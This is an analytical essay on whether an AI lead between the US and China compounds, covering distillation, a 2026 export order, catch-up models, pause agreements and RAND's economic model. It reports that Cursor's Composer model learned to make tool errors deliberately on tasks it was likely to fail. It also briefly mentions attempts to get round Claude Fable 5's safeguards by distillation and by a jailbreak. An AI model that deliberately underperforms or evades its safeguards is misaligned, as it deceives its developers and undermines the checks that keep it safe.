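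Kimi K3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on office projects, but it is hard to explain as a copy because it came out only about five weeks later. Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline for about half of that time, and the September disclosure describes campaigns aimed mainly at Anthropic's older Opus models. Moonshot may have learned a lot from Opus, but it had to make the remaining improvements by other means.

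DeepSeek R1 is a more disputed case. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when R1 came out, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Outputs from OpenAI's models could have improved the general model that DeepSeek built R1 on. They are less likely to explain R1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users and DeepSeek published a training method that does not need it.

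Hacking provides some evidence that distillation matters. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil this ability from Fable, but gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public. Hacking is therefore the ability for which Chinese laboratories have had the least access to the best models to distil from, and their lag there is longer than for most other abilities. However, the lag may be longer simply because hacking is harder to learn.

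Distillation also leaves out much of what a laboratory needs to stay at the frontier. A student can learn what good work looks like without its developers learning how the leader trained the teacher, which experiments failed or what to try next. The developers still need a capable model to start from and enough chips to train and run it. Anthropic argues that the same shortage of chips that limits Chinese training also limits distillation. (The safeguards that stop a teacher from helping with dangerous tasks do not carry over either, it says.)

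### A better teacher helps the follower too

Distillation ties the follower's progress to the leader's, because the follower can train on the outputs of each better model the leader sells. During MiniMax's distillation campaign, Anthropic saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. As long as this continues, some of the leader's acceleration also reaches the follower, and the gap is less likely to compound.

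The follower can also use the leader's models to help with its research. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and study model designs, and that Zhipu used it to write training tasks and filter data. SenseTime allegedly used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Such access weakens the third premise, that the leader gets the speed-up first.

American companies can cut these ties by blocking unauthorised users. Anthropic looks for networks of linked accounts, asks suspicious users to verify their identity, blocks requests that look like distillation and shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. These measures make copying harder but have not stopped it. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that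 the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

A company can limit spillover further by keeping its best models for internal research, since outsiders need a model's outputs to distil it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

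Even a short delay before release could matter once research accelerates. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for three months before selling it. At the old pace of research, the best teacher model on the market is three months of progress behind the company's own best model. If research moves ten times faster, the same delay leaves a gap that would have taken two and a half years to cover at the old pace. The follower still gets a better teacher with every release, but the leader always has a much stronger model for its own research.

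Withholding models is expensive, however. Sales help pay for chips, and a company that stops selling its best model may lose customers to an American rival. Competition between American companies therefore helps keep the best models available for followers to learn from. A company would have more reason to withhold a model if the research the model could do were worth more than its sales, or if the government restricted all the companies at once.

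Anthropic's paper *2028* estimates that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing off Chinese access to both American models and restricted chips. That would be two to four times the recent lag of about six months. The paper does not show how Anthropic arrived at the figure or separate the effect of distillation from that of chips.

Restrictions would also do little to reduce spillover from Chinese laboratories to American ones. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models and methods, and Qi says that American companies have been absorbing Chinese advances in efficiency. If American laboratories become more secretive while Chinese ones stay open, the leader can keep learning from the follower after the follower has lost its best source of knowledge.

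### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already shown that it can cut off access to a model at short notice. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order was an export-control directive and that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

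The order seems to have been about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, rather than distillation. That was Anthropic's understanding of officials' concern, though the letter gave no details. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The suspension was brief. In late June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

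An order like this could stop followers from distilling a new model, but it could also slow the leader. The order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's best tools. If it had lasted, it could have hurt the American research that the government presumably wanted to protect.

### Stolen weights and leaked methods

The accusations of 2026 are mainly about models' outputs, but a follower could gain much more by stealing the weights. It would then have the whole model, including abilities that the leader blocks for ordinary users, and could immediately use it for research. The scenario in *AI 2027* includes this kind of theft. Keeping a model internal does not prevent theft, and makes it more attractive because followers have no other way to use the model. Security at the leading laboratories could therefore become more important as they keep more of their models internal.

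A thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and would have to steal again to get the next one. Stolen methods could be more useful in the long run, because a follower can apply them to its own future models. Axios noted that in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Blocking distillation doesn't prevent this kind of theft, and a company can't keep its methods from the researchers who use them.

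## A leader–follower model of catch-up time

If American companies succeed in closing off their models, Chinese laboratories will have to rely more on their own research. How much this would widen the American lead depends on how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model that separates this progress from what the follower achieves through its own research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, mainly wanted to know how long a leader could pause AI development, alone or by agreement with its rival, but the equations also cover a leader that never pauses.

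### Own research plus a share of the gap

The model measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI automates the engineering work of machine learning, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability, F, rises at this speed:

leader's speed = φ(F) × √(research compute)

The factor φ (phi) is the research productivity of AI with capability F. It grows tenfold as F rises from 0 to 1, which is how the model represents the feedback loop. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Together, these two effects make the leader's progress about 28 times as fast at the end of an 18-month takeoff as at the beginning. The leader takes about 15 months to get from F = 0 to F = 0.5 and three more to reach F = 1.

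The follower's capability, F_B, has two sources:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

The follower's own research obeys the same law as the leader's but starts from a lower level. The second term is spillover, which Gan calls diffusion, and it closes a fixed share δ (delta) of the capability gap each month. If the follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to copy, so the term drops to zero.

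### Why a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the follower's own research adds a constant amount a each month, and the gap is G₀ when the leader halts. The gap then shrinks by a + δG a month, where G is whatever gap remains. After t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

The ratio u compares spillover with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

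In this example, the leader is again six units ahead and both sides advance one unit a month. Spillover provides 0.8 units of the follower's monthly progress and its own research provides 0.2, so u is 4 and δ is about 13%. When the leader halts, the follower at first gains one unit a month, as before, but as the gap narrows, there is less to copy. After six months the follower is still 1.9 units behind and gaining less than half a unit a month, and it takes 12 months in total to catch up. If it had done all its own research, it would have kept gaining one unit a month and caught up in six months. At a steady pace, the calendar lag therefore equals the catch-up time only if the follower doesn't depend on the leader.

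The same equation applies when the leader keeps moving. If the leader advances at a constant speed ν (nu), the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. If the leader speeds up to ten units a month while the follower's own research stays at 0.2, the gap levels off at about 74 units, a lag of a little over seven months, because spillover alone then brings the follower 9.8 units a month. In this model, a follower that never automates its research can nearly keep pace, and the gap keeps growing only if the leader keeps accelerating. But the follower depends more on spillover than before, and if the leader now stopped, catching up would take 29 months instead of 12.

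### Where the 81% comes from

Gan took the model's main targets from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It assumed an 18-month takeoff "for the sake of example", put the American lead at four to eight months, and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The model uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months.

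These two numbers nearly determine the result. If catching up takes twice as long as the lag, the constant-speed formula implies that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from spillover. In the full model, where research accelerates, the share starts at 81% and δ is 10.6% a month.

The 81% therefore follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates and is not a measurement of how much Chinese laboratories copy. The six-month lag agrees with recent comparisons of released models, but no leader has halted long enough for anyone to measure the catch-up time. The share is also sensitive to the lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94% and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

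The calibration also makes the follower very weak on its own, with research equal to what the leader could do using 1.7% of the leader's compute. The United States has perhaps five to ten times as much compute as China, which would suggest 10–20%, unless Chinese laboratories use their chips much less productively. In Gan's version with a stronger follower, equivalent to about 18% of the leader's compute, spillover supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, and the follower takes 7.6 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

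### The gap at the end of the takeoff

The formula for the leader's full-speed path also shows how the gap would grow if the follower repeated that path exactly six months later, an example the paper does not work out. The gap is 0.058 at the start. When the leader reaches 1, in month 18, the follower is at about 0.29, where the leader was in month 12. The gap is then about 0.71, 12 times as large as at the start.

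A slower takeoff would help the follower less than one might expect. If the takeoff lasted 36 months and the other parameters stayed the same, the follower would be at about 0.40 at the end, because the leader would still cover 60% of the scale in its last six months.

The follower in the paper does slightly better than this, because a wider gap brings it more spillover. When I solve its equation month by month, the follower is at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1, with a lag of 4.9 months. The gap of 0.64 is 11 times the original, yet the follower could close it sooner. Gan finds that the catch-up time falls from 12 months to a minimum of 9.9 during a full-speed race. By then the follower has more chips, and its own AI is far better at research than it was at the start.

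All this depends on δ staying constant. By month 18, the follower is absorbing about 11 times as much progress each month as at the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's argument about leaks at human speed or with Bostrom's comparison with cyclists. The table shows how much the assumption matters. It keeps the other parameters of the model and changes only the spillover:

| Spillover to the follower | Follower's capability when the leader reaches 1 | Calendar lag |
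|---|---|---|
| 10.6% of the gap each month, as in the paper | 0.36 | 4.9 months |
| Just enough to keep the lag constant | 0.29 | 6 months |
| Same amount each month as at the start | 0.11 | 11.5 months |
| None | −0.01 | 19 months |

In the last case, the follower has not reached the start of the scale when the leader reaches the end. The fourth premise, that spillover is slower than the leader's acceleration, is false in the first row and true in the last two. The rows differ in whether spillover speeds up along with the leader. A follower with more chips would depend less on spillover. According to Gan, a follower with half the leader's compute could match the leader's pace without any.

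### Slowing the follower down

A leader that wants more time can restrict the follower's chips or protect its own methods. Gan represents chip restrictions by two changes to the follower's research and better security by lower spillover:

| Change | Catch-up time if the leader halts |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Speed of the follower's own research cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
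| Spillover halved | 14.9 months |

Halving spillover gains the most time, but the three changes are not equally large. Halving the growth of research capacity has no effect at first, and after a year it leaves the follower with only 29% less capacity than it would otherwise have had. Cutting research speed by a quarter would require taking away about 44% of the follower's compute, because speed is proportional to the square root of compute. Small cuts of equal size gain about the same amount of time, with a 10% reduction in either spillover or the follower's own research adding about 0.6 months. The table also leaves out what each policy would cost and whether it would work, so it doesn't show that security is a better investment than chip controls.

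The gains are modest in every case. Even with half the spillover, the leader could halt for only about three months longer than before.

### A follower that overtakes and still loses

Surprisingly, a leader in the model can pause long enough to be overtaken and still finish first. Suppose both countries agree to a 36-month pause at the start of the takeoff, but the follower secretly carries on while the leader keeps its word. The follower catches up after 12 months and then leads for about two years. The original leader restarts in month 36 and still reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6.

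There are two reasons. First, once the follower is ahead, it gets no more spillover, and its own research runs at only 13% of the speed the leader would have with the same capability. By month 36 it has covered only about a fifth of the scale. Second, the leader's compute has kept growing, and its research capacity is now eight times what it was when the pause began, so a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months now takes 3.6 months.

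The leader can briefly lose the lead and still finish first here only because the follower is extremely weak, so a real leader could not safely rely on coming from behind. In another of the paper's variants, the follower's own research is worth about 7% of the leader's compute instead of 1.7%. Under the same equations, the follower then reaches the end of the scale around month 37, ahead of the leader. In the 18% variant, it finishes around month 31, before the leader has restarted.

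Overtaking could also matter before either side finishes. For example, a government might use a temporary lead in hacking or military planning. When analyzing agreements, Gan assumes that losing the lead is itself a strategic loss.

### Plan A

A pause by the United States alone could last a year at most before the follower caught up, even on the paper's assumptions. A pause agreed with China could in principle last much longer. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026. Its "Plan A", which the Project recommends but does not predict, would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

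In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. They track down the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that the other country's inspectors can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Companies in both countries keep training better models, up to a ceiling that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

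On this account, China has a reason to accept the deal because it is behind and the deal would effectively enforce a tie. Companies would have to publish their frontier research, and laboratories in other countries would be free to catch up. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, gives the authors' estimate of a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens.

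The plan's central weakness is that chips accumulate while software does not improve. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates from the scenario's figures that world compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as it would have been without the deal, and about 600 times as fast in 2040, when one that would have lasted a year could be over in a day.

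Plan A acknowledges this problem and proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that neither would have to attack the other's territory. Forethought doubts that either would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own. In 2040 China would have 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%, but destroying the new chips would return them to their old shares of 8% and 80%.

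### How long a mutual pause can hold

Gan reaches a similar conclusion from the catch-up equations. During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both sides' compute keeps growing, so a follower that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would therefore become too slow within the first year, although the visible gap would not have changed.

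Whether the pause holds then depends on the cost of monitoring. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, both get 1.0. A country therefore does better by cheating unless the chance of discovery is at least 32%. As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, reaching 32% takes more intensive and expensive monitoring. Once a follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months, monitoring would cost each country more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race.

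| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Countries equal in capability and compute, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
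| Countries equal in capability and compute, with a six-month lead decisive | never |

The last two rows are awkward for Plan A, which deliberately makes the two countries more equal. A large lead protects an agreement because the follower must first close the gap. If the follower stays six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The features that make the deal attractive to China and help prevent a monopoly also leave less time to respond to a violation.

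The 18.9 months are not a forecast for Plan A, however, because Gan's pause begins at the bottom of the capability scale and Plan A's begins near the top. The model also omits the option of destroying a cheater's compute, which would remove much of the advantage built up during a pause if it worked. On the other hand, the square root in the equations may understate that advantage. In the model, ten times as much compute makes research only about three times as fast, compared with five times in the estimate that Forethought takes from Plan A's authors.

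### Chosen payoffs and fixed investment

Gan chose the values of restraint, cheating and racing for illustration, without evidence to calibrate them. These values assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race. If the risks instead come from the model's own takeoff, in which a race is 80% likely to end in catastrophe, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. The length of the takeoff has much less effect. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, the baseline date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

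A more important omission for the compounding argument is that neither country can change its investment in response to the other. In the model, compute doubles every six months whether a country is ahead, behind or pausing. But a follower that lost access to American models might spend more on its own research, which would make it less dependent on them and shorten the catch-up time. A pause might reduce demand for new chips, or governments might stockpile them in case the deal failed. The model also leaves out the extra revenue that a leader could earn from better AI and use to pay for more compute, a feedback that RAND's wider economic model includes.

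## RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

A country with better AI can also extend its lead by using it. As AI does more of an economy's work, it brings in income that can pay for more chips, and developers learn from wide use where their models fail. The economist Tobias Sytsma built RAND's model to test whether these effects could make a lead permanent even if AI never speeds up its own development.

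RAND defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower has no policy that could restore the balance in time. Under this definition, a lead is decisive because of how it will grow, not because of its current size.

### Gaps that feed one another

The model compares two economies that have AI able to do any job a person can. It tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower:

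- technology (T), how productive each unit of human or AI labour is
- deployment (D), how much AI labour the economy adds to its human labour
- hardware (H), the capacity to run AI
- capital (K), all other buildings and equipment per person

Together they determine the income gap, Y. All the gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the two economies are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. After a temporary head start, the gaps change as follows:

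yearly change in T = λT × T + β × D

yearly change in D = λD × D + ρ × T − τ × (D − H)

yearly change in H = λH × H + μ × Y

Y = 0.3 × K + 0.7 × (T + D)

Each gap shrinks on its own if its λ (lambda) is negative and grows if its λ is positive. The other letters represent links between the gaps. Developers learn from deployment and improve the technology (β), better technology makes AI worth using for more tasks (ρ), and income pays for hardware (μ).

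The τ term applies only when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead. The leader then lacks the chips to run all the AI it wants to use, so its deployment falls towards what its hardware allows. The leader also learns and earns only from the AI it runs, so H replaces D in the first and last equations.

λT combines two things that the compounding argument keeps separate. Spillover lowers it, and AI that improves itself raises it. A positive λT therefore means that the leader's self-improvement outpaces spillover, which is the fourth premise of the argument. The model can show what follows from that premise, but not whether it is true.

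### When a lead compounds

If hardware is plentiful and λT is negative, a lead compounds when

β × ρ > λT × λD

The left side is the strength of the loop from deployment to technology and back, and the right side is how quickly the two gaps fade by themselves. λD is negative throughout the simulations, so if λT is positive, the right side is negative and a lead always compounds.

If hardware limits deployment, the loop runs from income to chips, then to deployment, technology and more income. The condition becomes

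β × μ > λT × (λH + μ)

The model's four cases combine these two situations with fast and slow investment in other capital:

| | Hardware plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts fast | Learning from deployment can make a lead compound, and income follows at once | Spending income on chips can make a lead compound |
| Capital adjusts slowly | Same condition, but the income gap opens later | A lead still compounds if the same inequality holds, but more slowly |

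If the leader suddenly becomes twice as productive, its income relative to the follower's doubles when capital adjusts quickly. When capital adjusts slowly, relative income rises by only 62% at first and takes 8 to 14 years to cover half of the remaining distance to doubling. Slow investment gives the follower time, but it does not make a growing lead shrink.

### A lead that compounds without self-improving AI

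RAND illustrates the model with several archetypes. In the "development flywheel", all three gaps fade quickly by themselves, but learning from deployment is very strong:

| Parameter | Range in the simulations | Flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λT, technology gap by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | −0.2 |
| λD, deployment gap by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | −0.2 |
| λH, hardware gap by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | −0.2 |
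| β, learning from deployment | 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| ρ, deployment due to better technology | 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| μ, hardware bought with income | 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| τ, strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 |

With plentiful hardware, β × ρ is 0.81 and λT × λD is 0.04, so the lead compounds easily. With scarce hardware, β × ρ is 0.09 and λT × λD is 0.02, so the lead still compounds.

The leader's head start lasts six months and puts it about 30% ahead in each of the three areas. With fast capital, and ignoring how the head start gradually fades, the equations give a fivefold income gap after about six years and a 100-fold gap after about 13. With unlimited chips, the gap reaches 100-fold in about three and a half years. Scarce chips therefore slow the leader down a lot but don't help the follower catch up, because the leader can afford to add chips faster.

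In another archetype, the "stable gap", gaps fade at 15% a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With unlimited chips, the lead would compound too. When chips are scarce, it shrinks so slowly that halving it would take about 30 years.

### What 4,000 simulations found

RAND drew parameters at random from these ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years. It used head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with both fast and slow capital. It labelled a run "DEA-100" if the lead was compounding and the income gap reached 100-fold within that time. If the two economies start out equal, a gap that large means the leader grows about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

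| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Lead shrinks | 21% |
| Lead compounds but stays below 100-fold | 28% |
| DEA-100 | 51% |

The DEA-100 share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow capital to 62% with a 24-month head start and fast capital. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so a lead that is decisive by RAND's definition can still be small for decades.

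Of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs, 1,942 had a positive λT, which RAND calls an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the others, the 100-fold gap came from the loop from income to hardware, and in two it came from learning from deployment alone. Runs that started with learning from deployment usually ran short of chips as deployment grew, and spending on hardware then became the main cause. RAND puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, though some runs with an explosion took three years.

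RAND concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage but not necessary. In the model's equations, a positive λT always makes a lead compound. But a lead can also grow while technology is spreading to the follower. The follower may copy the leader's models successfully and still fall behind because it cannot afford as many chips to run them.

The headline percentages are a poor guide to how likely these outcomes are, because RAND drew λT evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs should have had an explosion by construction. Assuming that share, roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a 100-fold gap, but only about 5% of those without one did. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely should therefore put the chance of a 100-fold gap far below 51%.

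The top of that range is also questionable. Forethought estimated that automated research could make software progress three to six times as fast, and RAND used four. Ordinary software progress is about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale, so the extra progress would be 4.2 a year. RAND assumed that half of this matters for technology in general and that the leader keeps a quarter of the advantage after spillover, which gives about 0.5. But that figure is the speed at which the gap would widen, whereas the model multiplies λT by the size of the gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. The two speeds are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

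### How strong the learning and investment loops are

RAND had no data for β or ρ, so it let both range from no effect to a very large one. At a β of 0.9, a country using AI twice as widely as its rival would gain an 87% advantage in technology every year from that experience alone.

Real examples show much smaller gains so far. Cursor, an American maker of a coding tool, trains its Composer model directly on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In one test, users kept the model's edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. Learning from users can also go wrong. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model tried to use a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make such errors deliberately on tasks it was likely to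 fail. The test figures come from one product and do not measure β, but they don't suggest an effect close to 0.9.

The evidence on μ is better because investment is easier to measure. RAND's range corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, from roughly the 2025 level to a wartime effort. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, not all of it for AI, at 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% in 2009–2024.

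In the flywheel example with scarce hardware, the lead compounds only if μ is above about 0.036, or 3.6% of GDP on RAND's scale. Current American spending would not be enough, even with the example's very strong learning effect.

In the model, income from AI pays for chips, but companies are now buying chips in the hope of future income. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will probably invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Investors are still waiting to see when this will pay off. If the returns disappoint, spending could fall, which would weaken the loop.

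### Why late action fails against an explosion

RAND also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. Each policy stays in force for the rest of the run. The table shows how many of the runs that had reached a 100-fold gap no longer did so:

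| Policy | With an explosion | Without an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works well without an explosion because it weakens several links in the loop at once. In the flywheel example, medium denial applied once the gap reaches fivefold would leave a gap of about 32-fold after 20 years. Strong denial would keep the gap between fivefold and sixfold.

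In an explosion, most of the growth comes from λT. Containment does not change λT, and even strong denial lowers it by only 0.06. If λT starts at 0.25, the middle of its positive range, strong denial lowers it to 0.19, and even without the other loops the logarithm of the technology gap would double every 3.7 years instead of every 2.8. The policies fail partly because RAND modeled them as small relative to the explosions they had to stop. A follower that could halve the leader's research speed might do much better, though it is hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could do that.

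RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with an explosion support this better than the runs without one. When the follower acts at the earliest point tested, strong denial prevents about 25% of explosion-driven DEA-100s, twice as many as when it acts at the fivefold mark. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early dates, and switching from weak to strong denial at the fivefold mark triples the success rate.

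These results are hard to apply to the United States and China because the follower restricts the leader in the model, while American chip controls do the opposite. Such controls could strengthen the loops that RAND's policies are meant to weaken.

### A follower that adopts faster

China's AI Plus programme promotes the use of AI across the economy, so China might lead in deployment while trailing in technology. RAND suggests that China's ability to deploy AI and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage without the best models, and that export controls aimed at frontier models may therefore not be enough. But the simulations do not test this, because the leader never starts behind in any of the three areas.

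The model's results depend on whether chips are scarce. With plentiful hardware and the flywheel's parameters, leads in technology and deployment count equally. A country with technology half as good but three times the deployment would eventually pull ahead in both. It could even start with someone else's model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor, an American company, improved a Chinese model for its own users by training Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Chinese companies can do the same with any open model.

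When hardware is scarce, a country learns only from the AI it can run. In the flywheel example, a hardware lead then counts about three and a half times as much as a technology lead of the same proportion, and wanting to use more AI makes no difference. A country that adopts AI readily but has few chips would have to rely on cheap, efficient models or build data centres faster than its rival.

### How much depends on the assumptions

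RAND assumes in its model that AI can fully replace human labour. It also considers the case where AI and people are imperfect substitutes, and finds that this can make deployment either more or less valuable. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 2. If deployed AI is equivalent to a quarter of the human workforce, 1% more AI raises total effective labour by 0.33%, compared with 0.2% under full substitution. If it is equivalent to nine times the workforce, 1% more AI adds 0.75%, compared with 0.9% under full substitution. RAND does not consider elasticities below 1, where people would remain essential and a shortage of human labour would limit the gains from deployment.

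Growth depends heavily on whether AI fully replaces people. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares AI that assists people with AI that works autonomously. If autonomous AI were forgone until 2045, other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth. If AI remains mainly an assistant, much less extra income would feed the loops in the newer model.

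RAND also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, so wider deployment always helps the country that achieves it. If accidents are common, a country that deploys quickly could suffer more of them. Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in withstanding accidents could compound into a decisive one, which would give a slower but more careful country another way to win.

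The equations are linear in the logarithms of the gaps, with constant parameters, so a compounding lead never levels off. The flywheel example reaches an income gap of about a million to one after 20 years, which should not be read as a forecast. RAND acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would eventually stop widening, though it might still be very large.

Faster spillover could prevent the compounding. The fastest spillover in RAND's simulations closes about a quarter of the technology gap in a year, while the rate Gan uses to estimate catch-up time would close about 70%. At Gan's rate, the flywheel example stops compounding once hardware limits deployment. RAND's slower rates come partly from studies of how fast research investments lose value. RAND also measures technology across the whole economy, which probably spreads more slowly than AI models do.

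The two economies in the model do not trade either. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which RAND cites, argues that trade would make it much harder for one country to outgrow the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a larger trading bloc and grow faster. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. AI could then direct workers in German factories to build robots, and much of the new physical capital would be in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow everyone else only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

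Even a 100-fold income gap might not let the leader impose its will. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the American economy is 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet North Korea's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating the country. Forethought's Tom Davidson replied that a large enough technological lead might eventually defeat nuclear deterrence.

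Constant parameters also make the follower's policies look more durable than they would be. In RAND's simulations, a restriction works as well after ten years as on its first day. But Sytsma (2026) finds in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Restrictions such as export controls then weaken even if governments leave them unchanged, so they delay others' access to a capability but may not prevent it permanently.

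## American chip export controls and the compounding-lead argument

A restriction that only delays a follower could still decide the outcome if the leader's advantage compounds during the delay. This is now one of the main arguments for American export controls on AI chips, but it was not the original one, and government announcements still give other reasons.

### How the controls began

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In advanced chips it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", because so many other technologies depend on them. On October 7 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China, citing weapons development, military decision-making and human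 rights abuses. Sullivan's reason explains why a lead in chips is valuable, but it does not imply that the lead will grow by itself.

Expectations about AI also motivated the 2022 controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) quotes the historian Chris Miller, who traces them to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials were thinking of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute. If scaling laws hold, a country with fewer chips will have worse models, whether or not AI ever helps with research.

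Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed just within the limits. The October 2023 update changed the performance thresholds and added measures against circumvention, including a worldwide licence requirement for sales to companies based in China (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Brookings attributes this update to a belief that superintelligence was near and that delaying China by a few years would give the United States a permanent advantage. That belief may have motivated some officials, but most of the changes closed gaps in the 2022 rules, and military concerns alone would have justified closing them.

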